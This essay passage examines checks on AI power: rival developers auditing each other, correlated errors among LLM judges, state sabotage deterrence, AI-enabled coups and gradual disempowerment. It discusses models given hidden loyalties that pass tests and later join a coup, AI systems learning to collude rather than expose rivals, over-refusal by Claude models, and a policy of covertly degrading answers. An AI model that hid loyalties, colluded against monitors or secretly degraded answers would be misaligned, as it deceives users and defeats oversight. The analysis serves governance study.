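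James Madison explained in the *Federalist* essays of 1788 that officials in each branch of government need both a personal motive and a constitutional means to resist the other branches. A legislature can refuse to fund a president's project, and a court can refuse to enforce an unlawful order. AI companies often have a motive to check one another, but they can't inspect a competitor's laboratory or block its next release.

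Market competition provides a different check. A company can win customers by showing that a competitor's product is unsafe, as long as the customers are the ones in danger. But the victims of AI misuse often aren't the developer's customers. A hospital that loses its records to an intruder using an AI model may never have bought anything from the model's developer, so it can't punish the developer by taking its business elsewhere.

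Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied governance in which separate bodies make their own rules within a wider system. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared communities that shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. Some communities had managed their shared resource for centuries, although many economists had expected them to use it up unless a state or a private owner took charge.

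In many of the irrigation systems, farmers took turns drawing water. The farmer whose turn was ending wanted to continue, and the next wanted to start early. Both were at the canal, so each stopped the other from cheating with almost no effort.

Ostrom found eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to share. The table gives rough judgements of how five of them apply to AI.

| Ostrom's condition | Leading AI developers | People who run downloaded models |
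|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows who belongs to the group | Yes | No |
| Members help to make the rules | Yes, through standards and lobbying | Hardly |
| Monitors are members or answer to them | Partly | No |
| Penalties start small and rise | Possible | Only if someone identifies the offender |
| Members can settle disputes cheaply | Not yet | No |

The other three are rules that suit local circumstances, a government that respects the group's right to organise, and, in large systems, small groups nested inside bigger ones. Communities that lacked several of the eight often failed. At Bodrum in Turkey, trawlers, charter boats and other newcomers kept joining the fishery, and the fishers never agreed on rules to limit the catch.

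Ostrom's work therefore supports mutual oversight among a few known developers much better than among everyone who can download a model. It also concerns harms that a community can survive. A farmer who takes too much water pays a small fine and stays in the community. A small first penalty makes little sense if the first offence could cause a pandemic.

Rivals can probably hold one another to account only if four things are true:

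- They can observe one another.
- They gain by exposing wrongdoing.
- They fail in different ways.
- They are roughly equal in strength.

### What developers can see of one another

Developers can test any rival's product they can buy. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and relaxed some safeguards so that each could run its own safety tests on the other's models. Each company published unfavorable findings about the other's models. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

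Neither rival could see how the other trained its models or what it was testing internally, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during internal tests. Competitors can examine an open-weight model much more closely, as the signatories of the July open letter pointed out, but they can't see what people do with it.

Letting competitors see more of each other's work can increase risk. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modelled teams that can finish a powerful AI sooner by taking fewer precautions. In their model, the danger grew when teams knew more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks. The danger could also grow with the number of teams. Developers would therefore do better to show competitors their safety records and incident reports than their progress.

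### When silence pays

Some companies expose their competitors' failures. Since 2014, a Google team called Project Zero has looked for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own. It normally publishes a flaw if the maker has not issued a fix within 90 days. Apple and Microsoft have both had to hurry out fixes as a result.

A failing that every developer shares is harder to expose. Suppose two developers each save $2 million a month by skipping the same safety test, and a scandal at one would force both to run it. If they expect the secret to last two years, each gains $48 million by staying silent, so neither would speak up for a smaller reward.

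AI systems may not need an explicit agreement to avoid exposing one another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, and they punished any program that undercut the others. AI systems rewarded for exposing one another, as Brin proposes, could likewise learn that retaliation would hurt them more than the reward would help.

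The more rivals there are, the harder it is for them to keep a shared problem secret, because any one of them can reveal it. Governments can make it harder still. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has promised immunity from criminal charges to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, if it qualifies. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. A similar offer to the first AI developer that reveals a shared safety failure would be easy to try.

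Competition can also make everyone less careful. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's call that September for companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei wanted common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The need for such an agreement suggests that competition does not already reward caution.

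Ferguson distrusts how quickly nearly everyone agreed. A pact among rivals can relieve the pressure to cut safety work, but it can also shield its members from one another's scrutiny. Outsiders should ask whether each company is still free to test the others' models and publish what it finds.

### Checkers that miss the same faults

Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of the faults in a system. If they err independently, the share that all three miss is

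0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If they miss the same faults, together they still miss 10%, and the second and third have added nothing. Partial overlap is nearly as bad. Suppose 5% of the faults are invisible to all three, and each independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each checker still misses 10% overall, and together they miss slightly over 5%. A hundred more checkers with the same blind spot could not bring that below 5%.

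In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin acknowledges that reciprocal accountability needs a diversity of types, designs and minds. Language models are less diverse than one might expect from the number of companies selling them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would explain part of this agreement. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

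Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by luck, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Goel and colleagues corrected for this with

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

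Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model 41%.

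Larger panels do not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. Independent errors would have produced less than one such case. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, they are worth about

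k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone managed 71.8%.

Even these correlations can understate how often all models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be as low as 3% or as high as 8%.

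An obvious remedy is to have one company's model check another's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this helps so little. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults and their errors have correlation r, together they miss

p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If two checkers each miss 10%, that change would reduce the share both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each checker's miss rate to 5% would reduce it to 2.0%, even at the higher correlation. In the experiment, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the activity,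 but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A more accurate checker is therefore usually a better choice than one from a different company.

All these studies use questions with known answers, and none shows how often models would overlook each other's misconduct. Still, the way AI spreads probably makes shared mistakes more common, because thousands of open-weight models are modified copies of a few originals, and distillation can pass mistakes from one developer's model to another's. Different kinds of evidence should be more independent than different models. For example, a tester can run a suspected exploit against a copy of the system, and an investigator can compare an AI's account of its work with the server's own records.

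In hacking, shared blind spots also help defenders, except against an intruder with an unusual model or a skilled human colleague.

### Unequal rivals and cheap attacks

The leading developers are close enough in ability to test one another's work, but few other organisations are. Barak notes that more intelligence requires ever more computing power, data and electricity, so the number of organisations at the frontier may stay small even while older capabilities spread. A university with an older open-weight model can find some faults in a new closed model, but it can't match the developer's own testing.

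Brin's rewards could widen the gap. An AI that earned 5% more computing power for each rival it exposed would have about 2.7 times its original computing power after 20 successes. The best informer would soon be too strong for anyone else to check. Rewards that expire, or that the AI can't use to expand, would reduce this risk.

Equality is also of little use if attacking is much cheaper than defending. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on simulated company networks cost about $42 each. At that price, an intruder could attack 10,000 organisations for $420,000. If each organisation had to spend another $5,000 a year on security, together they would pay $50 million, more than 100 times as much. This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because the simulated networks had nobody defending them and many real attacks would fail. Defenders can also share costs, since one repair to a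 common program protects everybody who installs it. This makes Buterin's programme promising for software, provided somebody pays for the repairs.

In biology, where attackers probably have the advantage, Buterin's own reasoning implies that a society should build its defences before it spreads the capability.

### Sabotage between states

States can check one another by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed about to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival would sabotage the project, fearing either that it would succeed or that the AI would escape its makers and could threaten everyone. Each state expects this sabotage, which should deter it from trying to dominate. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States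 and China are already in roughly this position.

Their main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with hardly any human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. If this sped up progress even tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

A rival could respond in stages:

1. It spies on the developer's staff and facilities.
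2. It secretly steals model weights or corrupts the training.
3. It openly uses cyberattacks to disable data centres or their power supply.
4. It bombs them.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to announce these stages in advance, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody mistakes an ordinary AI service for a bid for power. Hiding a data centre underground to protect it from sabotage would be difficult, because it could take three to five times as long to build.

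A state can sabotage a rival's AI project without first asking for an explanation, so sabotage is not itself a form of accountability. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat of sabotage could lead to something closer to accountability. A promise to stop means little if nobody can detect or punish a breach, but a government that fears sabotage has a reason to admit inspectors and prove that its projects are harmless.

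The nuclear comparison has limits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable victory would have to be before a nuclear first strike seemed worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of acting. If I is 1 and D is 1,000, victory must be worth about 112 to justify the strike when π is 90%, but 99,100 when π is 1%. Attacking an enemy that can almost certainly strike back is therefore very hard to justify. A state that loses the AI race may have no such ability to retaliate, so waiting gives it no safety, because it is dominated if the leader succeeds and shares the disaster if the leader loses control.

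Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on stopping a project early and does not need retaliation. But rivals must then see the project in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the key assumption that rivals can detect when a project reaches a certain level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than people.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals can check one another. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he points out that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can notice a better algorithm. American officials said the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised them with its R1 model in January 2025. Spying can also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent, because the agents who monitor a project could also steal from it.

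False alarms would be common even with good spies. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival has really begun a dangerous project. The spies detect 90% of real projects, but also raise the alarm in 5% of years without one. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049) = 27%

Nearly three in four alarms would be false, and a government might have only weeks to decide whether to act. The worry is realistic, since American forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in 2026 because of a chatbot's mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create such fears, and that agreed stages and inspections would reduce them. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, although David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it could take days or weeks.

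Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is that a state has little reason to stop its project, because it would lose about as much by stopping as it would if a rival destroyed the project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still push states away from the riskiest methods and make them spend money on protection instead of research. That aim is more modest and more believable than preventing superintelligence.

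*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds deterrence promising because, unlike a race, it slows both sides. But it warns that better security could make secret sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. States would then have only missiles left to threaten with, which would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence also gets harder as AI spreads. Stealing a rival's model weights gives another state the capability, and a state that trains a model across many small sites is harder to find and stop. Sabotage also does nothing about models that are already public, or about criminals who have no data centre to attack.

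Other researchers at RAND would instead make losing the race less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint. If a state could fall several months behind and still defend itself, it would have much less reason to attack a rival's data centres on uncertain evidence.

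## Holding the overseers to account

A government that can inspect data centres, block releases and switch off models can also use those powers to punish its critics or favour its friends. A company that decides who gets a dangerous model first has a smaller version of the same power. Courts, elections and the press restrain rulers partly because rulers need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and taxpayers to pay, and any of these people can refuse. AI that replaces them would weaken that restraint.

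### Coups that need few people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. They start from the number of people a coup needs. If it needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing and warning the public, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%.

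The same formula describes how a dangerous capability becomes riskier as more people hold it, but here the large number of people protects society. The example exaggerates this protection because people in a coup watch one another, and many will join if they expect it to succeed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove the need for human supporters in a coup. In one, a head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader, so nobody in the chain of command would refuse an illegal order. The researchers want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. They also say that governments should set rules for their own use of AI, and that no single official should control enough military AI to seize power.

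The head of an AI project could also give models a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then join a coup after the army deployed them. If models help train their successors, they could give them the same loyalty. The proposed remedies are audits that look for hidden loyalties, strong security against tampering, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

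The last danger is that a few people in a company or government might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They could use it to gain power step by step until a coup became feasible. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers disclose what their systems can do and share the most capable ones with several institutions that can check one another.

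Nobody has yet staged such a coup, and armies still consist mostly of people. The threat depends on AI that can replace most soldiers, so it is more distant than AI-assisted hacking. Audits for hidden loyalties look feasible, but Anthropic's exercise with a planted objective showed that they need deep access to the model. A project leader who controlled the auditors' access could keep them from finding anything.

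Several institutions can share powerful AI without publishing its weights. Courts, a legislature's investigators and opposition parties could all use the same closed model as the president's staff. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend agreeing on the rules early, while nobody knows who will be in a position to abuse the technology. At that stage, even powerful leaders have a reason to support limits, because the limits would protect them from someone else.

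### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of their institutions without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states, economies and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute, that need disappears, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. They examine three ways in which states depend on citizens:

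- Governments rely on citizens for taxes, so they have a reason to educate them and give them a say. If most revenue came from AI companies' profits, that reason would weaken.
- Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that abuses the population they come from risks losing their support. Automated forces would remove this risk and could predict and stop protests.
- People write, interpret and enforce laws, and use discretion as they do so. If AI took over much of this work, the law could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI.

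Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it earns a great deal from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. However, it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army. Its example therefore suggests that established institutions can survive the loss of one kind of dependence on citizens, but gives little indication of whether they could survive the loss of every kind.

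Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can corrupt one another as well as keep one another in check. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence both politicians and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If AI took most jobs and the state supported everyone from taxes on AI, citizens would still have an income, but they would rely on the state for it, and the state would no longer need their work or taxes.

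As safeguards, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments track the share of the economy that goes to AI, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws are becoming. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation. Other proposals include faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent individual citizens.

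Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions on AI give up some of its benefits, so companies will try to get round them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't. They expect such restrictions to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence. A critical paper, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that scenarios of this type assume uninterrupted technological progress. Slower progress would leave more time to notice the loss of influence and respond.

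Spreading AI widely is a reasonable defence against a coup, which requires a few people to have something that others lack. It is much weaker against gradual disempowerment, because competition could drive people out even if every company and ministry had equally good AI.

### A company's choice of who gets access first

Much of the power over AI already lacks ordinary safeguards. In 2026, for example, Anthropic chose which organisations could use its best hacking models before anyone else. Organisations with early access can repair flaws in their systems while competitors remain unaware of their own, and those competitors may be exposed when attackers gain similar capabilities.

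Anthropic said publicly that it restricted access to give defenders a head start. That justifies having a list, but doesn't explain why a particular hospital or software project is on it or not. An organisation that Anthropic turned down could ask again but couldn't appeal to an outside body, and at first no authority reviewed the selection. After the government intervened in June, Anthropic could restore Claude Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations, with the government's approval, and was still negotiating over its other partners at the end of the month. The government was helping to decide who got access, rather than independently reviewing Anthropic's decisions.

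Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives a more troubling example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could make its product's answers worse, without telling the user, when the user seemed to be training a competing AI. Researchers objected, and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to decide.

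Public criticism worked in that case, and Bovens would count the damage to the company's reputation as a consequence. But it worked only because researchers learned of the policy. A user who receives a slightly worse answer usually can't tell whether the company intended it or the model made a mistake.

Private companies can normally choose their customers, and somebody had to decide quickly who would get Mythos first. But the law has treated some essential services differently. Since 1887, American railways have had to serve customers without giving any of them an unreasonable preference. A similar rule for early access to AI would not have to open access to everyone, but it could require developers to publish their eligibility criteria for defenders, give reasons for refusals and let an outside body review them.

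### The unpublished order of June 2026

The other decision was the Commerce Department's order to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to shut off both models for everyone. At first the public knew of the order mainly from Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the department had sent a letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish the letter.

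Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) therefore had to guess the legal basis. The department had probably, it thought, used its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for activities that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has fairly regularly sent companies letters of this kind about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and public rules often follow. The letters usually concern particular customers, and Just Security called an order covering every foreigner in the world unprecedented.

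When the letter reached the press, it turned out to rely on other powers. If specialists in export law could not tell which power the government was using, an ordinary customer had little hope of challenging it.

The secrecy also made it impossible to rule out a bad motive. Just Security notes that the Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so some people suspected the government was singling the company out. Amazon's report about Fable 5's safeguards gave officials a genuine reason for concern, and OpenAI had to limit its next release to government-approved partners. Both facts suggest that the order was not simply retaliation, but neither explains why it had to be so broad.

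Appeals were possible in theory. An appeal within the department ordinarily goes to an under secretary, who works for the commerce secretary. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the usual rules for judicial review, so a challenger in court generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. One customer sued, but the government lifted the order within three weeks, faster than most courts decide such a case.

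Private talks settled the matter instead. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, who said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to settle rather than fight. The department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

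Some of these commitments, including earlier access for government testers, are probably good for safety. But a government that can switch off a company's main product by letter can obtain promises that no law requires, and the public can't tell what else officials asked for. The only outside experts Anthropic names as having tested its old and new safeguards work for CAISI, the government's testing centre. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

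The government had a fair argument for keeping part of the case secret, since describing the jailbreak could have helped attackers. But it could have published the order's legal basis, the type of danger and what Anthropic had to do to end the order. Just Security recommended guidance along these lines, including whether other models might face the same treatment. A judge could have examined the secret evidence in private, as American judges already do with some surveillance requests.

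Both leading developers objected to the process. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) quotes Anthropic's call for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI said that case-by-case government decisions on access should not become the long-term default. Anthropic did not oppose the power itself; Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that its CEO, Dario Amodei, had argued two days before the order that the government should be able to block dangerous models.

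A bipartisan bill from July would put a similar power into law. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such a law would settle who may give the order, but whether it prevented another episode like June's would depend on how narrowly it defined an emergency and who could challenge the decision.

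### Designing for distribution from the start

Boaz Barak thinks better procedures are not enough if only a few parties control the most powerful AI. In *All Watched Over*, he argues that the distribution of AI's power has to be "baked into the DNA" of how people build and use it. He doubts that a temporary concentration of power would lead to a decentralised society, and compares the idea to violent revolutions that end in authoritarian rule.

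Barak accepts that the risks are real, but he points out that real threats have often served to justify excessive powers. There were Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy era, and there were real terrorists when the National Security Agency built the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. He thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it in either case. In his view, pursuing perfect safety from AI would fail and would also take away people's freedom.

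His historical model is the 1970s hobbyists who wanted to replace large corporate computers with small, cheap ones and helped bring about the personal computer. He admits that AI has so far gone the other way, and he leaves open what institutions or technical designs would distribute its power.

Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons in which universities, companies and governments share computing power and access to the best models, so that scientists don't have to join a secretive laboratory to work at the frontier. He compares this with the internet, whose inventors kept its basic protocols open even though telephone and computer companies had strong reasons to close them. He also argues that more researchers would find more mistakes, which would make AI safer.

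The internet is only a partly encouraging precedent. Its protocols stayed open, but a few companies came to dominate search and social media. Konwinski concedes that a commons could not match the budgets of the largest developers and that capable AI could help people make biological weapons. He rejects the view that AI should be open whatever the risks, so his commons would still need someone to decide which models were too dangerous to share.

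The main reply to both is that widely spread power can also destroy accountable institutions. People who suffer repeated attacks that the courts and police can't stop may support a leader who promises to ignore the usual limits on power. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note that terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite helped expand government surveillance in the United States.

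El Salvador is a more recent example. After gangs killed 87 people in three days in March 2022, its legislature declared a state of emergency that suspended several civil rights for 30 days, then renewed it every month for years. Murders fell sharply and President Nayib Bukele became very popular. In 2025 his allies abolished presidential term limits. The killings made it much easier to persuade voters that the country could do without checks on the president. They don't explain everything, though, because Bukele's allies had already replaced the country's most senior judges in 2021.

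A wave of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or power stations could create similar pressure. Barak's position is therefore strongest where defences are good enough for society to tolerate wide access. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue against relying on central control, because if a government restricts AI and neglects its defences, the damage will be greater when the restrictions fail. For hacking, both arguments favour wide access and heavy spending on defence. For biological weapons, where one attack could be catastrophic, some central control is hard to avoid, so those who exercise it need limits on their power.

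### A checklist for central powers

The table lists six conditions for any central power over AI and applies them to a regime that Anthropic proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. The regime would require the largest developers to test their models, publish a summary of the results and bring in independent evaluators. The government could block or deter the use of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fine companies in proportion to their worldwide revenue.

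| Condition | Question | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Has a legislature granted this power for this purpose? | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| Published criteria | Can developers tell in advance what would trigger it? | Clear about who is covered, less clear about how much risk is too much |
| Time limit | Does an order lapse unless somebody justifies renewing it? | Yearly review of which developers are covered, but no stated limit on a block |
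| Independent review | Does somebody outside the agency check the evidence? | Partly, through evaluators that developers engage |
| Appeal | Can those affected get a decision overturned? | Judicial safeguards, which a law would have to spell out |
| Divided control | Do different bodies make the rules, test the models and hear appeals? | Partly |

Congress had not created the legal basis by late 2026. Senate negotiators discussed a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also involve federal courts, according to Rozen (2026) in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Senator Maria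 Cantwell published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. They would address biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes any of these worse. It is harder to define when a risk is significant enough to justify a block. For jailbreaks, Anthropic and its partners have begun drafting a scale with four measures: how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. With a published scale like this, the government would have had to say in June what made Amazon's finding so serious.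 But companies should not have the final say on a scale that determines when the government can act against them.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of a rival plan from OpenAI, shows how much depends on such definitions. The plan relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later the government still had not settled how to define the incidents that companies must report.

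Time limits matter for tests as well as blocks. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to test each model before release but could not block it, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and a team needs six weeks to test one. CAISI would need four teams to keep up. With two, about four in ten models would come out before it had finished testing them. If developers instead had to wait for the tests to finish, a slow or hostile agency could block a release by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise is a short deadline that the agency can extend only by giving a judge specific reasons.

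A law could also take effect before anyone is ready to apply it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a Senate bill that would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a mandatory testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that don't comply. Khan expects reliable tests and a supply of qualified assessors to take years to build. If Congress overrode state laws before then, no working rules could be left in the meantime. Anthropic's proposal reduces this danger by leaving state laws in place unless the federal law is at least as strong.

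Independent review is weaker than it looks, because each developer would hire its own evaluator, as the factories in Gujarat did. The agency needs a check too, and the full text of Anthropic's framework calls for "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards against overbroad discretion. Khan writes that in American law, procedural safeguards usually mean that an agency announces a proposed rule, takes public comments and gives reasons for each change. These steps also make it harder for regulated companies to influence the agency in private.

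Users, not only developers, should have a right of appeal. In June, hospitals and security researchers lost access to tools they relied on, and the company that negotiated for the tools' return had its own interests to protect. Users could at least be allowed to submit evidence and ask for a temporary exemption.

The largest gap is in divided control. Anthropic's rules would apply to companies but not to governments that build models for their own army or police. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar regard such models as one of the most likely routes to a coup. A legislature could require the same tests for government models and send the results to a committee that includes members of the opposition.
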